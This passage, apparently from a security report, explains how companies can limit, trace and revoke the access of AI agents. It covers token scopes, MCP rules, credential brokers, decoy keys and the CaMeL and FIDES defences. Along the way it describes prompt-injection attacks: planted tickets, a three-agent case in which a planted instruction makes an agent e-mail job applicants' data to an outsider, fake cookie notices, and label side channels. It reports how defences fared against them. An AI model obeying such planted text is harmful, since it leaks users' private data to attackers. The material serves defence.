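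Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, along with contact details and basic account records of some customers and partners. It said that the agents had not accessed model weights or source code, that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. It accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, by not disclosing everything it had done. In its own report, quoted by TechRadar, Cathedral argues that weaknesses in ordinary enterprise software can compromise even the most advanced organizations. The agents got in through the supplier's software, which a graph of Anthropic's own systems might not have included.

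## Limiting, tracing and revoking each component's access

The example company needs its staff assistant, so it has to limit what an attacker gains by misdirecting the assistant or stealing its credentials. When the assistant looks up Ms Okafor's payment in the customer database, up to seven controls apply to the request, roughly in this order.

| Control | Route it closes | Route it leaves open |
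|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for each agent | One stolen key opens everything that several components share | Anything that agent may do itself |
| Narrow scopes | A thief or a misled agent uses rights the task never needed | Misuse of the rights the task does need |
| Tokens valid for one service | A compromised connector uses its token at other services | Misuse at that one service |
| Token exchange | A back-end program receives a broad token and reuses it | An intruder in the agent requests exchanges in its name |
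| Tokens bound to their holder | A token copied from a log or database works on any machine | An intruder on the agent's own machine uses its key |
| Short lifetimes | A thief finds an old token that still works | Theft of the refresh token, and anything done within minutes |
| Approval for risky actions | A misled agent pays or deletes without anyone noticing | Actions that need no approval, and people who approve without reading |

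Most of these controls work against attackers who steal credentials, but they do much less against prompt injection, because a misled agent presents a valid token to the correct service from the expected machine. Narrow scopes can keep an agent misled by a planted ticket from reaching the code repository, but they can't protect the payment functions it needs for its work.

### Identities and scopes

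*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, gives each agent exactly one identifier and a short-lived credential that proves control of it. Its six authors work for AWS, OpenAI, Okta and three other companies. The draft calls static API keys an "antipattern" for agents because a key works for anyone who has it, doesn't identify the agent and is hard to replace. The system that issues the credentials can also check the agent's software and server at each renewal, and refuse to renew the credential if either has changed.

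At the example company, separate identities would let the public assistant read the vector store without the indexing program's right to write to it.

Many agents use connectors that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. In MCP, a connector is called a server, and an application such as the staff assistant contains a client. MCP's *Security Best Practices* recommends that a client start with a token that allows only low-risk actions, such as reading. If the client attempts an action the token doesn't allow, the server rejects the request and lists the scopes (permissions) needed, and the client requests a new token. This process is called step-up authorization.

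Two details of the design tend to widen a token's access. If a server doesn't specify the scopes at the start, the client requests every scope the server advertises. When a client steps up, it should request its earlier scopes along with the new ones, so that it keeps permissions it still needs. A token that starts with few scopes may therefore have most of the server's scopes by the end of a long task. Accumulating scopes this way saves the user from repeated consent screens, but a company could reasonably decide that rare and dangerous actions, such as deleting records, need a separate token.

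### Why an MCP server may not pass a token on

The current rules are in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), dated July 28. A client must specify which server it wants a token for, both when it asks for permission and when it collects the token. The server must check that the token was issued for it, and it "MUST NOT accept or transit any other tokens". If the server needs data from another service, it must get a separate token from that service's authorization system, as Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) explains.

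Suppose the company's database connector broke this rule and forwarded the assistant's token to the customer database. The connector and the database would both have to accept the same token, so an intruder in the connector could use that token at any other service that accepted it. The database's log would attribute the request to the assistant instead of the connector that made it. If the connector also forwarded tokens without checking them, a thief could send it a stolen token and use it to get data out of the database.

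An attacker who takes over the connector still gets the separate token that the connector uses for the database. The rule also depends on the authorization system, which may ignore the server name that clients must include in every token request. If it does, the server must confirm in some other way that the token is meant for it.

Authorization is optional in MCP, so not every server has to follow these rules. Servers that run on the user's own computer and exchange text directly with the client should not use this process. They get their credentials from their environment, often as environment variables.

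*Security Best Practices* also describes a confused deputy attack on a connector that uses a single client ID to give many clients access to an outside service, such as a mail provider.

1. A user approves the connector at the mail provider, and the provider stores a cookie in the user's browser to remember this.

2. An attacker registers a client of their own with the connector and sends the user a link.

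3. The user clicks. The provider finds the cookie, assumes the user has already agreed and skips the consent screen.

4. The connector sends the resulting authorization code to the attacker's client, which exchanges it for a token.

The provider receives only one client ID, so it can't distinguish the attacker's client from the one the user approved. The connector therefore has to ask the user to approve each new client before it contacts the provider.

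### Exchanging tokens and binding them to a holder

A connector may consist of several small programs that pass a request along. Under RFC 8693, the token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues, each program can trade the token it received for a narrower one. Kasselman and colleagues recommend going further with transaction tokens, which are valid for a single transaction. If the staff assistant requests a £40 refund to Ms Okafor, the transaction token can include the amount. Someone who finds the token in a crash report can't change the amount to £4,000 or use the token to request a different refund. However, if a planted ticket made the assistant request £4,000, the system would issue a valid token for that amount.

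RFC 9449, an internet standard published in 2023, defines a way to tie a token to the program that requested it. The program creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps one private. The identity provider puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With each request, the program uses the private key to sign a proof that includes the address, the type of request and the time. The service checks the proof against the fingerprint, so a thief who has copied only the token can't use it. If Salesforce had supported this method and Drift had used it for its stored OAuth tokens, with the private keys kept somewhere else, the attacker would have needed those keys as well.

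Mutual TLS, an older method, ties the token to the encrypted connection between two programs. Kasselman and colleagues point out that this link often breaks because proxies and gateways end one connection and start another. Signed proofs still work through these intermediaries, but a service must reject old or misdirected proofs to prevent replay. Neither method stops an intruder who runs code on the agent's machine. Special hardware can prevent the private key from being copied, but the intruder may still be able to make the hardware sign requests.

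MCP's basic rules don't require any of this. Clients send ordinary bearer tokens.

### How long a stolen token works

Let L be the lifetime of an access token, and let D be the time between the theft and the moment the company revokes the refresh token. Assume that services accept an access token until it expires, and that the thief has everything needed to use the refresh token. Then:

- if the thief has only the access token, exposure is at most L;
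- if the thief also has the refresh token, exposure is at most D + L, because the thief can get one last access token just before the revocation.

The table compares an eight-hour token with a ten-minute one. The averages assume theft is equally likely at any point in the token's life.

| What the thief has | Eight-hour access token | Ten-minute access token |
|---|---|---|
| Access token only | Up to 8 hours, 4 on average | Up to 10 minutes, 5 on average |
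| Refresh token too, revoked after three days | Up to 80 hours | Up to 72 hours 10 minutes |
| Refresh token too, never revoked | As long as the provider keeps renewing it | As long as the provider keeps renewing it |

The shorter lifetime reduces exposure by a factor of 48 if the thief has only the access token, but by only about 10% if the thief also has the refresh token and the company takes three days to react. Shortening the lifetime of access tokens therefore does little against someone who copies a database that also holds the refresh tokens. Even ten minutes is ample time for thieves who try a stolen key within seconds, as happened with the decoy AWS keys.

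Rotation partly protects refresh tokens. Each time a client uses one, the provider issues a replacement and stops accepting the old one. If a thief uses a stolen refresh token and the real client later presents the same one, the provider can tell that two parties have copies and cancel both parties' access. MCP requires rotation for public clients, applications that can't store a secret securely, such as programs on a user's computer. Rotation doesn't help if the real client never uses its token again, for example because an employee tried a tool once and forgot about it.

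### Approval for risky actions

In the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, an authorization server can refuse a risky request or first ask the user to confirm it, for example with a notification on the user's phone. If the user clicks "Approve" in the assistant's own window, the agent must still get the authorization server to issue a permission, because an intruder who controlled the assistant could fake the click. The draft uses an existing OpenID Foundation protocol for the notifications, but the protocol is poorly suited to approvals needed in the middle of a task.

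The notification should show the recipient and amount from the request itself. A summary by the model could be misleading, because the ticket that misdirected the model can also influence the summary. The company also has to limit approvals to a few kinds of action, perhaps payments, deletions, large exports and permission changes. If workers have to approve every database query, they will soon stop reading the requests.

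### Keeping the secret away from the model

A model can't reveal a credential it has never received. Kasselman and colleagues say that the language model must not have access to the agent's credentials or to those for its tools. One way to meet this requirement is a credential broker, which is software separate from the model. The model names a connector and describes the request, and the broker adds the credential, sends the request and returns the answer without the credential. Because the credential never enters the context, it can't get from there into chat histories, logs or an agent's memory.

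In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested such a broker, Corvic Security Vault, on September 27, 2026. All of them work for Corvic AI, which makes the product. They ran code in the isolated environment where agents' programs run and tried to find or misdirect the credential. The code could use a connector to FRED, a source of economic data, in one experiment and a connector to GitHub in the other.

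The code searched 20 environment variables and 12 places where programs often keep credentials. It requested credentials from the cloud provider's internal addresses. It also sent requests to three services that return whatever they receive, and to two unrelated interfaces, to test whether the vault would attach the credential to a request for the wrong destination. The credential appeared in none of these places, while a request to GitHub succeeded because the vault attached the credential. All 16 probes gave the results the researchers expected.

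The FRED connector failed to log in because the vault put the key in the request's header, while FRED requires it in the web address. Kenney and colleagues scored this failure separately from the 16 probes because no secret leaked. That is fair for a security test, but only one authenticated call worked in the whole study.

The study has no leak rate for agents without a vault, so it can't show how much the vault reduces leaks. Its before-and-after comparison consists of the researchers' own scores, calculated by multiplying likelihood by impact, with a maximum of 25.

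| Threat | Rating without the vault | Rating with the vault |
|---|---|---|
| A user pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Somebody reuses a long-lived stolen token | 20 | 8 |
| Planted text misdirects the agent | 25 | 12 |
| The connector has more rights than it needs | 20 | 15 |

The reduction for planted text is particularly uncertain because the experiments didn't include prompt injection. The researchers call such a test the most valuable next step. They also didn't test redirects, the renewal of OAuth tokens or a compromised destination. The order of the ratings still makes sense, because the vault would send a GitHub credential only to GitHub, but a misled agent might use it there to copy private code into a public repository.

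A broker is also a store of many credentials, like the one that the intruder at Composio reached. Most companies should still find it worth having, because a model's context is a poor place for a secret, but they have to protect the broker at least as well as the most sensitive system it can access. A broker would not protect the cloud key in the example company's old ticket, because the assistant reads that key as ordinary text.

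### Standards for agent identity in late 2026

None of the official work on agent identity is complete. NIST published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues on February 5, 2026, and it drew more than 600 formal responses. According to the consultancy IDMWORKS, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17 that includes research on agent authentication. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference session by a co-author of the concept paper, still refers to the project to demonstrate the technology as "planned".

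The workload identity working group at the IETF, which writes many internet standards, adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and had replaced it with its own version by September 2026. The draft mostly explains how to combine existing standards. Several of these come from the OpenID Foundation, including the approval protocol and a method for announcing that somebody has lost access.

Companies have begun to use a related IETF draft before the standard is final. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes how an application that a user has signed in to requests a signed statement about the user from the company's identity provider, then exchanges it for an access token at another service that trusts the same provider. MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which became stable in June 2026, is based on this exchange. An administrator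 decides which connectors each group of employees may use, and users see no consent screens.

Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, Anthropic has added it to Claude, and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code and connectors from Atlassian, Figma and others also support it. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that the open-source identity provider Keycloak has only an experimental version of the exchange, and that Keycloak advises against using it in production.

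This would help with the problem at Vercel, where an employee could grant broad access to an outside tool that the company hadn't chosen. It also gives administrators one place to see which connectors an employee's assistant can use. But every approved connector is attached automatically at the first log-in, including those the employee may never need, and each one is another system that an attacker could direct the assistant to with a planted sentence. Administrators can keep the convenience and limit the assistant's reach by approving connectors for small groups.

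Microsoft offers separate identities for agents in Entra. In 2025, Amazon introduced AgentCore Identity, which gives agents identities and stores the tokens they use for other services, and Google added agent identities to its Vertex AI platform.

*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes six changes in the latest MCP revision that apply familiar OAuth practices more strictly. For example, a client may not use credentials from one authorization server at another. The security vendor Tigera calls all six worthwhile, but objects that agent identity, delegation, audit and the authorization of each request remain outside the specification. The objection is sound, because even when a valid token identifies the client to an MCP server, the company still has to decide whether the agent should export a particular customer's payments on a given day.

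### Logs that identify the user and the agent

Kasselman and colleagues list what an audit log must record about each decision:

- the agent
- the user or system it acted for
- the resource or tool
- the requested action, and whether the system allowed it
- the time, and an identifier shared by all entries for the same request
- any assessment of risk that influenced the decision
- any later revocation, and its cause

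The draft also requires logs that reveal tampering. The logs shouldn't contain whole tokens, only an identifier or a hash (a fingerprint computed from the token). A shared identifier lets an investigator follow one question from the assistant through a connector to the database. Model Context Protocol (2026) documents a common way for clients and servers to pass such identifiers.

An investigator couldn't use this list to trace a prompt injection back to a planted ticket, so the company should also record which passages were in the context when the model requested each action. Recording only the passage numbers is enough if the index keeps old versions, and it avoids creating another copy of the text.

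### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential, also called a honeytoken, opens nothing of value and raises an alarm. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, tested decoys inside a model's context in a study published in June. If an attacker gets the model to reveal one credential at random, the chance of detection is:

P = k/(m + k) × (1 − β)

Here m is the number of real credentials in the context, k is the number of decoys, and β is the chance that the detector misses a decoy in the output. With one real key, four decoys and the 1% miss rate the researchers measured in a small test, P is 4/5 × 0.99, or about 79%. The formula assumes that the attacker can't tell the decoys from the real key. If the context labels one key as the customer database key, the attacker can ask for that one.

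The researchers combined the decoys with two other monitors. One examined the model's internal activity for signs that it was about to reveal a credential. The other estimated how much of a secret had leaked over a whole conversation. They used attacks from four public collections and tested for false alarms with 1,000 harmless requests.

| Monitors in use | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
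| Decoys only | 30% | 0% |
| Decoys and a filter on the model's input | 82% | 15% |
| Decoys and the conversation score | 71% | 0.8% |
| Internal activity only | 88% | 1.5% |
| All three monitors | 94% | 1.8% |

Decoys alone did badly because a text detector has to recognise the decoy in the model's answer. An attacker can avoid detection by asking for the credential in an encoded form or by getting a real credential instead of a decoy. The three monitors combined caught most attacks, but a 1.8% false alarm rate would mean 90 false alarms a day for a company with 5,000 harmless requests a day. Companies also lack the access needed to monitor internal activity in most commercial models, and the researchers tested this method only on open models with up to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

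In a separate test, the researchers wrote 50 conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight attempts to extract a small part of a secret. The conversation score detected 90% of these conversations, and the decoys detected 6%. In the undetected conversations, the attempts came early and the conversation ended before the score reached the limit. Chauhan and Revankar call these results preliminary. The most serious gap is that the prototype doesn't check the data an agent sends through its tools, so it would miss a stolen key e-mailed by the example company's assistant.

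A decoy that raises an alarm when somebody uses it avoids this gap. The company could put a decoy cloud key in an old ticket and have the cloud provider report any attempt to log in with it. This would work even if the attacker had encoded the key or sent it out through a tool. The alarm comes only after the theft, and it never comes if the attacker works only through the assistant's own connections, as in Costello's attack on ServiceNow. But such a decoy costs almost nothing and should rarely cause a false alarm.

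### Deleting a connection and revoking its token

Disconnecting an AI tool may delete only the tool's own copy of a token, as Hyperagent warned its users. A stolen copy would then still work, so Composio directed its customers to a separate function that sends the provider a request to revoke the token.

The order matters too, because a standard OAuth revocation request has to include the token. A company that deletes its copy first may have to find the grant in the provider's settings. After an intrusion, a sensible order is:

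1. Revoke the refresh tokens and grants at the provider, and cancel API keys there.

2. Deal with access tokens that are still valid. The company can wait for short-lived ones to expire, or have its services reject them immediately.

3. Look for access that the intruder may have created with the stolen token, such as a new device, account or key.

4. Delete the stored copies.

5. Try the old credentials and confirm that they fail.

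For step 2, the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets an identity provider notify other services when it ends a session or disables a user. Services that receive the notice can immediately stop accepting the user's tokens, which would remove L from the exposure calculation. However, Kasselman and colleagues make subscribing to these notices optional, so a company has to find out which of its services subscribe. Another draft, by Looker, Bastian and Bormann (2026), defines a published list that a service can check to see whether a token is still valid.

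Step 5 takes a few minutes and is easy to skip. Cline deleted the wrong token, and LiteLLM never revoked its leaked master key. In both cases, one login attempt with the old credential would have revealed the mistake before the attackers exploited it.

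## Separating data, model contexts and networks

A company can revoke a stolen token, but it can't revoke the staff assistant's own tokens every time a stranger's ticket misleads the assistant. It can instead arrange its systems so that a misled assistant can reach little valuable data and has no way to send it out. The design rule is that one model's context should not combine untrusted text, private data and the ability to act or send data without a check outside the model.

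### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The best-known form of this rule comes from Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against letting one agent combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Such an agent can read an attacker's instructions in the untrusted content, fetch the private data and send it to the attacker. Even without an email tool, an agent that can load images from the web can leak data by putting it in an image's address. Willison is also rightly skeptical of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because attackers can keep trying.

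Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published four months later, allows an agent at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things and communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent needs human supervision or another reliable check. The example company could apply the rule to its staff assistant in three ways.

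| Property removed | One of Meta's methods | What the staff assistant could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Filter sources by author | Look up payments and send mail, but not read tickets |
| Sensitive access | Run the agent in a sandbox without private data | Read tickets and reply, but not look up payments |
| Power to act or send | Have a person confirm each action | Read tickets and payments, and draft an e-mail for the worker to send |

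The two rules differ mainly in the third property. Willison is concerned with theft, so his rule would allow an agent that can delete records but can't send anything out. Meta counts the deletion as a change and would forbid it. The Rule of Two is therefore the better guide for an assistant that can issue refunds.

Both rules depend on somebody correctly listing what an agent can touch. Cline's issue-sorting agent could not change the company's code, but it could reach a build cache, which few reviewers would have listed as a sensitive system. Sessions are also less separate than they seem, because a poisoned memory or index can bring a stranger's text into a new session. Meta lets an agent change which properties it has partway through a session, for example by browsing the web first and then opening internal systems with its outside communication turned off. This is safe only if the agent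 also loses the ability to change those systems, because the web pages are still in its context.

The main objection is that many useful assistants need all three properties. To answer Ms Okafor properly, the staff assistant has to read her ticket, look up her payment and send her an e-mail. Meta concedes that some popular uses will not fit its rule, such as background jobs where asking for approval would be disruptive or pointless. Willison advises people who combine tools from different sources to avoid the trifecta entirely. To follow that advice, the example company would have to give up much of what it bought the assistant to do.

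### Four boundaries

Companies usually divide their indexes by who may read each document. They also need to divide them by who may write to them, because a refund policy and a customer's ticket can have the same readers but different authors. An assistant with powerful tools should search only an index that approved staff and programs can write to. Text from the public can go into another index, for assistants that can do little harm. This boundary weakens as people move text around, because if an employee pastes a customer's complaint into a monthly report, the indexing program will treat the whole report as the employee's writing.

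Model contexts can also be separated. In 2023 Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern, in which a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text so that the privileged model, which can call tools, never does. An instruction planted in the text can then corrupt the quarantined model's summary but can't make that model send it anywhere. Because the summary may still contain the instruction, ordinary software has to store the summary and let the privileged model refer to it only by name.

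Outbound network limits restrict which addresses a component can contact. The staff assistant's server needs to reach the model provider and the company's own systems, but not arbitrary websites. This limit would stop an agent on that server from sending data out in a web request, as Copilot did in the EchoLeak demonstration. It would not have stopped ShadowLeak, because the agent in that attack ran on OpenAI's servers. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a company permits outgoing mail, a misled agent can still put the data in a plausible e-mail. Meta suggests a finer limit for a travel assistant, under which the assistant may open web addresses that a trusted source returned but not ones the assistant composed itself.

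The last boundary separates development, indexing and production, each with its own accounts. An indexing program has to read the source documents and write to the index, but it doesn't answer users. A production assistant needs only read access to the index. Developers can usually work with invented tickets. Shared parts undo this separation, as Cline found when its job for test releases held tokens for ordinary releases. The example company should also keep its backups in a second cloud account, so that one stolen key can't delete both the servers and the backups.

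These boundaries apply an older idea called zero trust. NIST's 2020 publication on it, SP 800-207, advises organizations not to trust a user or device merely because of its place on the network. A policy engine decides each access request, and an enforcement point in front of the resource carries out the decision. The customer database would therefore check every request from the staff assistant, even though both run inside the company.

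A misled agent can still pass such a check because, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out, a valid credential doesn't establish which actions its holder may take. The check doesn't show whose text led to the request. Schneider advises companies to list the places where untrusted text enters, the points where it spreads (such as summaries and messages between agents), and the actions it must not control. Software then checks for untrusted influence just before those actions. CaMeL and FIDES, two designs from 2025, do this automatically.

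### CaMeL: plan first, read later

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, builds on the dual LLM pattern. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. CaMeL would handle the worker's question about Ms Okafor's refund as follows.

1. The privileged model receives the worker's question and descriptions of the tools, but no tickets or records. It writes a short program that looks up the refund and, if the company hasn't paid it, sends an apology to the address in the customer database.

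2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It labels each value with its source and the people who may read it.

3. If the program needs a fact from a ticket, such as an order number, the quarantined model extracts it. A planted instruction can make this model return the wrong number, but can't add a step to the program.

4. A value that depends on other values keeps a record of their labels.

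5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the values and their labels, then allows or refuses the call. In one banking test, for example, the policy allows a change of password only if the new password came from the user.

Steps 1 to 3 protect the sequence of actions, and step 5 protects the data in them. Both are necessary. If a planted ticket changed the order number, the program would still follow the correct steps, but for a different customer.

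The privileged model has to plan for every outcome before it sees any data. It can write "if the refund is late, apologise", but it can't carry out an instruction such as "do whatever is on this list", because the steps are in the list.

### FIDES: read now, lose rights later

FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), chooses one action at a time and can look at untrusted text if it has to. It gives every piece of data an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read the data.

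When the system combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result takes the stricter label in each case:

- integrity(x, y) = trusted only if x and y are both trusted
- readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose support and finance staff may read a payment record, while finance and legal staff may read a contract. Then only finance staff may read a summary of both.

The context also has labels, and it starts as trusted because it contains only the operator's instructions and the worker's question. When the assistant fetches Ms Okafor's ticket, FIDES puts the untrusted text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model then has three choices.

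- It can pass the variable to a tool unread, for example to forward the ticket to a colleague.
- It can have a quarantined model answer a question about the ticket. The answer goes into a new variable, which is also untrusted.
- It can open the variable and read the ticket. The whole context then becomes untrusted.

Before a tool call, FIDES checks the labels against the company's policy. The policy may require a trusted context and trusted values for a consequential action, such as a payment. For an outgoing message, it can require that every recipient has the right to read the contents. If the assistant has opened a planted ticket and then requests a payment, FIDES blocks the payment regardless of how the model assesses the request.

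The policy may make an exception for a quarantined model's answer that can only be yes or no. An attacker can falsify such an answer but can't fit an instruction into it. A false "yes" may still do harm, since it could be enough to start a refund.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and a set of planted instructions for each setting. With GPT-4o and no defence, 152 attacks succeeded. With FIDES but without its policies, 21 succeeded, about as many as with a simple defence that removes unneeded tools at the start (20). With the policies on, no attack succeeded.

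The zero follows largely from the design, because the policies forbid the actions the attackers wanted. The labels were also unusually good, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. No company has a list of the attacks it will face.

The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Setting | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
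|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The average over the four settings falls from 84% without protection to 50% with FIDES. Hiding text in variables recovers some of what a basic agent loses under the policies, except in travel, where many tools were allowed to run in an untrusted context anyway. Some losses are intentional, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies should prevent. Others came from the model's errors in handling variables, and a stronger model, o1, raised the travel result from 41% to 68%.

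CaMeL has a similar drawback. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same 97 tasks, without attacks, it completed 49.

These models are old or small, and newer ones lose less. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on 112 industrial tasks that several agents had to complete together. It lowered success rates by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The team ran CaMeL without data policies, and adding them would probably have lowered success rates further.

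A defence also has less to prevent when the model is better, at least on a fixed set of attacks. Without CaMeL, GPT-4.1 obeyed the planted text 36.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 never did, in 949 attacked runs per model. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attackers have succeeded against every leading model in other tests. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack, so it matters most against attackers who adapt.

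### Fewer approvals

When an action is refused, the software can refer the decision to a person instead of ending the task. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that this makes the usual comparison unfair. Researchers compare a protected agent working alone with an unprotected, unsupervised one, while real products make users confirm most consequential actions. On this view, the benefit of labels is that people have to approve fewer actions.

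The PRUDENTIA agent adds two things to FIDES. It gives the planning model the labels and policies, so the model can avoid opening a variable just before it needs a trusted context. It also lets the user endorse a text once instead of approving each action that follows. If an e-mail lists ten jobs, the user gives one approval instead of ten.

With the model o4-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 73.2% of AgentDojo tasks and needed about 19 approvals in total for those tasks, while FIDES completed 75.7% and needed about 37. With o3-mini and no approvals, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1%, compared with 24.3% for an agent that stops before every consequential action.

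People should read requests more carefully when there are fewer of them. But endorsement makes a mistake on any one request more serious, because a user who overlooks a planted line in a long e-mail has authorised everything that follows from it. The experiments can't show how often this would happen, because Kolluri and colleagues simulated the approvals and assumed that a person would stop any harmful action.

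On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, between 15% and 61% of attacks diverted an unprotected agent. PRUDENTIA also stopped every attack there, and it needed no approvals. But the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read the untrusted text.

### How untrusted text gets through

CaMeL protects one agent at a time, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that its protection can fail when agents work together. They built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack.

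1. The first agent fetched the applicants' records from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to e-mail the data to an outsider. CaMeL treated the records as untrusted.

2. A coordinating agent had its quarantined model summarise the records. It then put the summary into a message to a third agent, which could send Slack messages and e-mail.

3. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's request. Its privileged model read the planted instruction and added the e-mail to its plan.

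Each agent followed its own rules, but the label disappeared when the text passed from one agent to the next. Multi-CaMeL addresses this by dividing every message between agents into an instruction, which may not contain anything that came from a tool, and a set of labelled variables. In the benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. On the industrial tasks, the change lowered performance by another 3.2 percentage points on average. A company with several connected agents, like ServiceNow's customers, would therefore need labels that stay attached to data whenever it passes between agents.

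False data can also steer an agent without adding any instruction. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it prepares for many possible situations. A typical plan has about 40 branches, compared with four on AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading unprotected models. But an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could make it take the "close the notice" branch and click through to the attacker's site. The plan allowed that click, so the control on the sequence of actions didn't block it.

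Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, criticise how labels are tracked. In CaMeL, when a secret determines whether a step changes a variable, the variable becomes secret only if the step runs. If the step doesn't run, the variable stays public, but its unchanged value still reveals something about the secret. A second leak comes from the software that retries a blocked program. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of the secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. The FIDES design explicitly allows some leaks of this kind, because an agent's choice of tools may depend on secret data. These are weaknesses in the guarantee, and *The LLMbda Calculus* reports no thefts that used them.

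Garby and colleagues wrote an alternative to CaMeL and used a proof-checking program to prove that its label tracking is correct. In AgentDojo's banking setting, it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policies off. Turning those policies on halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed. Attacks still succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, so a proof about how labels spread doesn't rule out every harmful result.

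CaMeL also can't enforce a rule about the whole task, such as "every ticket the agent opens must end up resolved or escalated", because it checks each tool call when it happens. An extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeLoT, checks the finished plan before any tool runs and returns a faulty plan to the model for repair. In a small test, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't express, so the test shows what the extension adds but not how often companies need it.

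### Government advice

The most direct official guidance is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published on May 1, 2026, with partners in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It warns that every component of an agentic system widens the attack surface, and that information flowing between AI and other systems blurs defensive boundaries. The agency's publication notice advises organizations to begin with low-risk tasks and enforce strict limits on privileges.

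S2i2's commentary *When Software Starts Acting on Its Own* reports that the guidance lists weak segmentation between agent environments as a design risk. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the guidance also recommends dividing work among agents to prevent cascading failures, and requiring human approval for actions where mistakes have serious consequences, including outbound network connections. Later Australian advice, summarised in GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, recommends isolating agents and strictly controlling how they interact with other systems.

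The evidence for these measures is uneven. Researchers have repeatedly tested separating planning from untrusted text, though mostly on benchmarks with known attacks. Dividing work among agents is less certain to help, because Peters-Gill's attack succeeded by crossing such a division. The best measurements of limits on privileges, such as Heat-ray's calculations, are still those for ordinary networks. Kolluri and colleagues counted human approvals but didn't test whether people make the right decision. None of the experiments with CaMeL or FIDES measured the effect of outbound limits alone.

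The advice to start with low-risk tasks is a judgement about how to act before such evidence exists. In a passage quoted by TinyFish, the agencies tell organizations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until evaluation methods mature. That is reasonable for the example company, which can correct a badly worded reply far more easily than it can recover a customer database that somebody has copied.

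### Redesigning the example company

The company should first revoke the cloud key in its ticket archive, which takes almost no effort. The table shows the reach recalculated after each of three changes, with the key left in place to isolate the effect of separation. Each row includes the changes above it.

| Change | Reach from the public assistant's server | Reach from a customer's ticket | Reach from an e-mail to support |
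|---|---|---|---|
| None | The other seven components | All eight | Seven |
| The public assistant can only read the store | The store, for reading only | All eight | Seven |
| Customers' text moves to an index that only the public assistant reads | That index, for reading only | Two: the index and the public assistant | Seven |
| A quarantined model reads incoming mail for the staff assistant | That index, for reading only | Two: the index and the public assistant | Two: the mailbox and the quarantined model |

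The first change gives the public assistant its own read-only identity. This stops an intruder on the assistant's server, but not an outsider who attacks by filing a ticket.

The second change splits the store into two indexes. One holds customers' tickets and the company's published help pages, and is the only one the public assistant reads. The other holds internal documents for the staff assistant. This also keeps the memo to the finance director away from website visitors. The company still has to filter the customer index so that each customer's search returns no other customer's tickets. Otherwise, one customer could read another's complaint or receive an answer altered by another customer's ticket.

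The result of two depends on closing some less obvious routes. If the company moves old tickets into the archive, the staff assistant can read them there. Customers may also enter their own names and delivery notes into the customer database, so the software has to treat those fields as untrusted even though the company owns the database.

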